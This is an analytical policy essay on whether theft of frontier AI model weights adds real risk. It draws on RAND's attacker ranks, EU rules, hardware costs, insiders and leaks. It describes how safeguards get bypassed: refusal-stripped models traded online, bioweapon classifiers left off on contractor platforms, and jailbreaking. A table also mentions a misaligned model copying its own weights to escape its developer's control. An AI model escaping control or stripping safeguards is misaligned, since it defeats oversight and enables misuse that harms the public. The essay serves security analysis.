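Biology is different because a software update can't protect people from a new disease. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first matched experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and later exceeded them by up to 60%. A copy of a model that gives good advice about a dangerous pathogen will give the same advice in ten years, and the pathogen will probably be just as dangerous unless someone develops a vaccine or treatment. Better disease monitoring and stricter checks on laboratory orders would also reduce the risk, but they take much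 longer to introduce than a software patch.

The marginal risk can still fall to zero if an open-weight model becomes equally good at dangerous biology. The stolen copy would be as dangerous as before, but stealing it would no longer give anyone an advantage. If open-weight developers filter dangerous biology out of their training data and companies protect their newer models well, an old unfiltered copy could remain the best source of help for many years. A stolen hacking model would lose much of its value over that time even if no other model matched it.

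### The EU's exemption for weaker models

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes part of the sceptics' reasoning. The code is a voluntary way for developers to meet their legal duties. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign it must protect their most advanced models against theft until they publish the weights or securely delete them. But a model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download.

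The chapter doesn't give a reason for the exemption, but it states a general principle that companies' efforts should be proportionate to the risk. The experts who led the drafting also wrote that the rules concern dangers specific to the most capable models. The exemption probably exists because a thief gains nothing by stealing a model when a better one is free. This reasoning applies the marginal-risk test, with an open-weight model as the best alternative to the stolen one.

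The exemption covers only security against theft and unauthorised access. A company must still take appropriate measures against misuse of the same model, including jailbreaking. A strict marginal-risk test would relax those measures too, since someone who can download a better model does not need to jailbreak this one.

The meaning of "inferior" matters because one model can be better than another overall but worse at something dangerous. Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook Fable 5 on a general index in November, after Moonshot had deliberately limited Kimi's hacking ability. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so someone who stole it would also get Mythos 5's skill at writing exploits. If a general score were enough to qualify for the exemption, a company could stop protecting weights that still give a thief hacking skills no free model offers. Comparing the models separately on each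 dangerous skill would prevent this.

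## Would those able to steal weights need them?

Sceptics can also argue that the attackers able to steal weights don't need them. Governments are the most able to break into an AI company, but they already employ weapons scientists and professional hackers and may have strong models of their own. Amateurs have none of these and so have more need of the weights, but they have almost no chance of stealing a frontier model. If this argument is right, theft adds little danger even where a private copy is much better than a jailbreak.

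The earlier formula for marginal risk left out the difficulty of the theft. Putting it back gives:

risk added by theft = sum over all attackers of (chance of obtaining the weights × marginal risk once they have them)

Sceptics claim that every attacker has either a tiny chance of getting the weights or a tiny amount to gain from them. This is wrong if some attackers have both a fair chance of getting the weights and much to gain. It is also wrong if a thief shares the weights, because people who could never have stolen them would then have them.

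### RAND's ranking of attackers

RAND interviewed about 30 specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry, then ranked attackers by their means in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ranking.

| Rank | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
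| 1 | Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading states pursuing a top priority | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

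Insiders have far less money and expertise than a syndicate, but they are in the third rank because they already have access to the company's systems.

RAND also defined five security levels, one for each rank of attacker. A system at a given level can probably stop attackers up to the matching rank, except that level 5 requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most top-priority state operations. In 2024 RAND considered level 5 "currently not possible". The specialists disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that had made the theft a priority.

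The ranking supports the sceptics' view that states are the most likely thieves. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 operations of the fourth rank a year. But the third rank fits the sceptics' argument poorly, because it includes criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist organisations and disgruntled employees, who generally have neither a frontier model nor a staff of weapons scientists. These attackers' chance of success depends on whether the developer has reached security level 3.

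### Whom Anthropic expects to keep out

When Anthropic strengthened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said the measures protected the weights against non-state attackers and that this first version would almost certainly have flaws. In 2026 it began requiring its security to guard against insiders as well, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi's review of the company's rules for handling dangerous models. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry protect weights even from chief executives, and names RAND's level 4, but this doesn't mean that any company has reached that level.

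Level 5 is further away. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft set of requirements, aims for protection against the leading states by 2028 or 2029. The first version focuses on buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to plan. Its drafters evidently don't think developers can stop such a state yet.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk assessment, the hacking ability of Anthropic's own models drove more of the changes to the assessment than any other subject. These included changes to the appendix on weight security.

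If Anthropic meets its aims, a thief would probably have to work for a state, as the sceptics suppose. But people without a state's backing have sometimes had much easier ways around the safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. Outside firms vetted them, but many of those firms couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about. The models presumably kept their refusal training, but someone could have avoided the classifiers by getting work as a contractor, without stealing the weights.

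### The hardware for a private copy

A thief also has to run the model. The memory this takes depends on the number of weights and on how precisely the computer stores each one:

chips needed = (number of weights × bytes per weight) ÷ memory per chip

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's H200, a chip for running AI models, has 141 GB of memory, so holding the weights alone takes eight chips. Eight chips hold 1,128 GB, which leaves 128 GB for the text the model is processing. Long tasks, or many copies of the model working at once, would need more memory.

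Developers of closed frontier models don't publish their models' sizes, so the true figure could be quite different. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers commonly compress models to a half or a quarter of their original size before serving them. If the original uses two bytes per weight, the compressed model uses one byte or half a byte. The table gives the minimum number of H200 chips for a trillion weights and for 2.8 trillion, the size that Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism thought an individual couldn't run at home.

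| Model size | Two bytes per weight | One byte per weight | Half a byte per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights | 15 chips | 8 chips | 4 chips |
| 2.8 trillion weights | 40 chips | 20 chips | 10 chips |

Renting is cheaper than buying for a short project. Rates vary with the supplier and the length of the contract, but at an assumed $3 an hour per chip, eight chips would cost about $210,000 a year. That is under 0.3% of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, according to figures that RAND cites. At $10 an hour per chip, the annual bill would be about $700,000.

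At $3 an hour, the amateur's whole budget in RAND's ranking would pay for about 42 hours, the professional hacker's for 17 days, and the syndicate's for nearly five years. So a criminal group or a small company could afford to run a stolen model of this size, and an amateur could afford to ask it a few hundred questions. The difficulty of getting the file is what stops people from using a frontier model this way. If they had the file, the cost of hardware would limit how many copies they could run at once, but it wouldn't keep many of them from using the model.

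### What a state would gain

States differ in how much they need a foreign model. China's developers publish models that trail the American ones by months, and Anthropic suggests in its statement on open-weight models that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army and security services. A state that can train such models has less reason to steal one, as the sceptics say.

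North Korea is a better test of their argument. RAND cites a claim that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on hacking operations, yet the country has no known frontier developer. A country can therefore be good at theft without being good at AI. North Korea could still download an open-weight model, so it would gain from a stolen model only what that model offers beyond the open one.

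Having experts doesn't remove the need for a model either. In Anthropic's exercises, users with more expertise got more out of its models than novices did, contrary to the assumption that novices have the most to gain. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) measures how much AI helps attackers by its effect on their speed, scale and depth. It judges that AI lets them work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. An intelligence agency may have all the hacking knowledge it needs but too little skilled labour, which a model can supply.

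Governments also seem to want this help. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. These cases show that states with their own experts still seek out American models, but also that states can use those models without stealing them.

A state's companies can also try to copy a model by training their own on its answers. The same article reports that Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models. But Brown and colleagues note that models made this way usually perform much worse than the original, so copying only partly substitutes for having the weights.

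### Banerjee's reasons to steal weights

Banerjee lists seven considerations that might bear on a thief's decision. Only one is directly about misuse.

| Consideration | Banerjee's assessment | Connection to misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Selling public access to the model | Unprofitable | Little |
| Learning how to build better models | Weights reveal little beyond the architecture | None directly |
| Removing the safeguards | Allows mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development | Direct |
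| Selling the copy to another state | Might bring in over $100 million, but probably less | Depends on the buyer |
| Using a model before its release | Valuable if it speeds up AI research | Mostly indirect |
| Publishing the weights out of conviction | Possible for activists, unlikely for states | Through everyone who downloads them |
| A misaligned model copying itself | Lets it operate without its developer's control | A separate danger, with no human thief |

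The first two are really reasons not to bother, as a reader pointed out in a comment. Banerjee makes an exception to the second. If a developer trained the model on internal documents, a thief might get the company's research secrets by asking the model for them. The reader doubted that developers put such secrets in the training data. Banerjee also expects anyone who can reach the weights to have stolen many of the secrets already, so a thief may not need to ask. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say secrets are also harder to protect than weights, because an employee can give one away in a short conversation.

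For a state that wants to catch up in AI, the best listed reason to steal weights is early access. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes AI research five times as fast. A lagging country could steal that model and use it to overtake its rivals, and no jailbreak would give it the same chance.

A state might pay to steal a model to speed up its own research, even if it doesn't want the model for weapons or hacking. Once it has the weights, using them for an attack costs little more. This weakens the sceptics' argument, because states that don't need help with misuse may still end up with a model they could misuse.

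### Insiders and weaker attackers

An insider doesn't need a state's resources to steal weights, and the specialists RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a major risk. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company limits authorised access to a few dozen people at most. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests a compromise in which more people can work with the model, but only through software that makes copying the weights difficult.

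An insider with no personal use for the model could still steal it to sell to a group that has one, or publish it out of a belief that AI should be free. If we consider only expert states and helpless novices, we overlook such insiders.

AI may also make weaker attackers more capable. Banerjee considers whether models will make attack so much easier than defence that groups with few skills could steal weights. He thinks this is very unlikely, and wouldn't worry much about those groups even if it happened, because states would be more dangerous thieves. This is a reasonable view of who would steal most often, but it overlooks the unusually large gains that a group with few skills would get from its first frontier model.

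### From one thief to everyone

Suppose a state gains 5 units of dangerous capability from a stolen model, and its copy has a 10% chance of leaking to 1,000 other groups, each of which would gain half a unit. The expected gain from the leak is 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.5, or 50 units, ten times the state's own. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a theft can be dangerous even if the thief hardly needed the model. The other groups' gain would last only until open-weight models caught up.

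A state would probably not publish a stolen model on purpose. Banerjee argues that admitting to the theft would harm the state's diplomatic relations and that AI companies would respond by tightening their security. The developer could also prove where the model came from, for instance if it had trained the model to respond to a secret passphrase. Brown and colleagues found that hidden marks in the weights were an effective way to trace a copy and needed few resources. Tracing might deter a government from publishing a model, but it can't retrieve a file that is already public.

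A state could also lose its copy by accident. RAND's list of severe breaches includes several at US intelligence agencies, and it cites a report on WikiLeaks' claim to have obtained a trove of the CIA's hacking tools. Stolen weights would be at risk in the same way. Compression makes a second theft easier, and Brown and colleagues estimate that it could cut the time needed to copy a model out of a data centre from months to days.

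### The trade in stripped models

The market for open-weight models gives some idea of what would happen to a leaked one. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The late-September count of 29,000 includes any repository that advertised itself as uncensored or without safeguards, so the two figures don't show that the number quadrupled in two months.

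Removing such models from the site is slow. In early October, Hugging Face took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. In November the same uploader still offered another stripped version, which refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but that distributing stripped models to everyone is different. The same distinction applies to theft, because once one skilled person has removed a leaked model's refusals and shared the result, others can use it without that skill.

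Users may not need the hardware either. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that a company began offering uncensored open-weight models, including GLM-5.3, through a web browser or an API in September 2026. The company says it wants to help defenders imitate attackers to test their own systems. Customers can add their own restrictions, but when the article was published the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks. Users of such a service give up the privacy of running their own copy.

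These models are much less capable than the best closed ones. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote a working exploit for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. If that test was similar to Anthropic's Firefox test, GLM-5.3 is slightly better than Opus 4.8 and far behind Mythos 5, which succeeded in almost 90% of attempts. A leaked copy of Mythos 5 would have given users of stripped models a far better tool than any they could download.

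A stolen model would probably spread less freely than an open-weight one, however. Hugging Face can host altered versions of GLM-5.3 because the developer published the original, but hosting a stolen model would bring immediate demands for its removal. How well such demands work depends partly on the model's size, as NTIA notes, because large models tend to run in commercial data centres, while criminals with their own machines could ignore the demands.

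### Known thefts and leaks

No developer appears to have publicly confirmed that an outsider stole the weights of a leading closed model. In 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably, citing Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's model. Both leaked after their developers had shared them with outsiders, so neither leak required a state's hackers. Both also became public, so people thought unable to obtain weights could download them.

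The absence of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security specialists it interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about never became public. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) classed the theft of model weights as a "Critical Safety Incident". A law requiring companies to report such incidents would improve the record, but only for the thefts they noticed.
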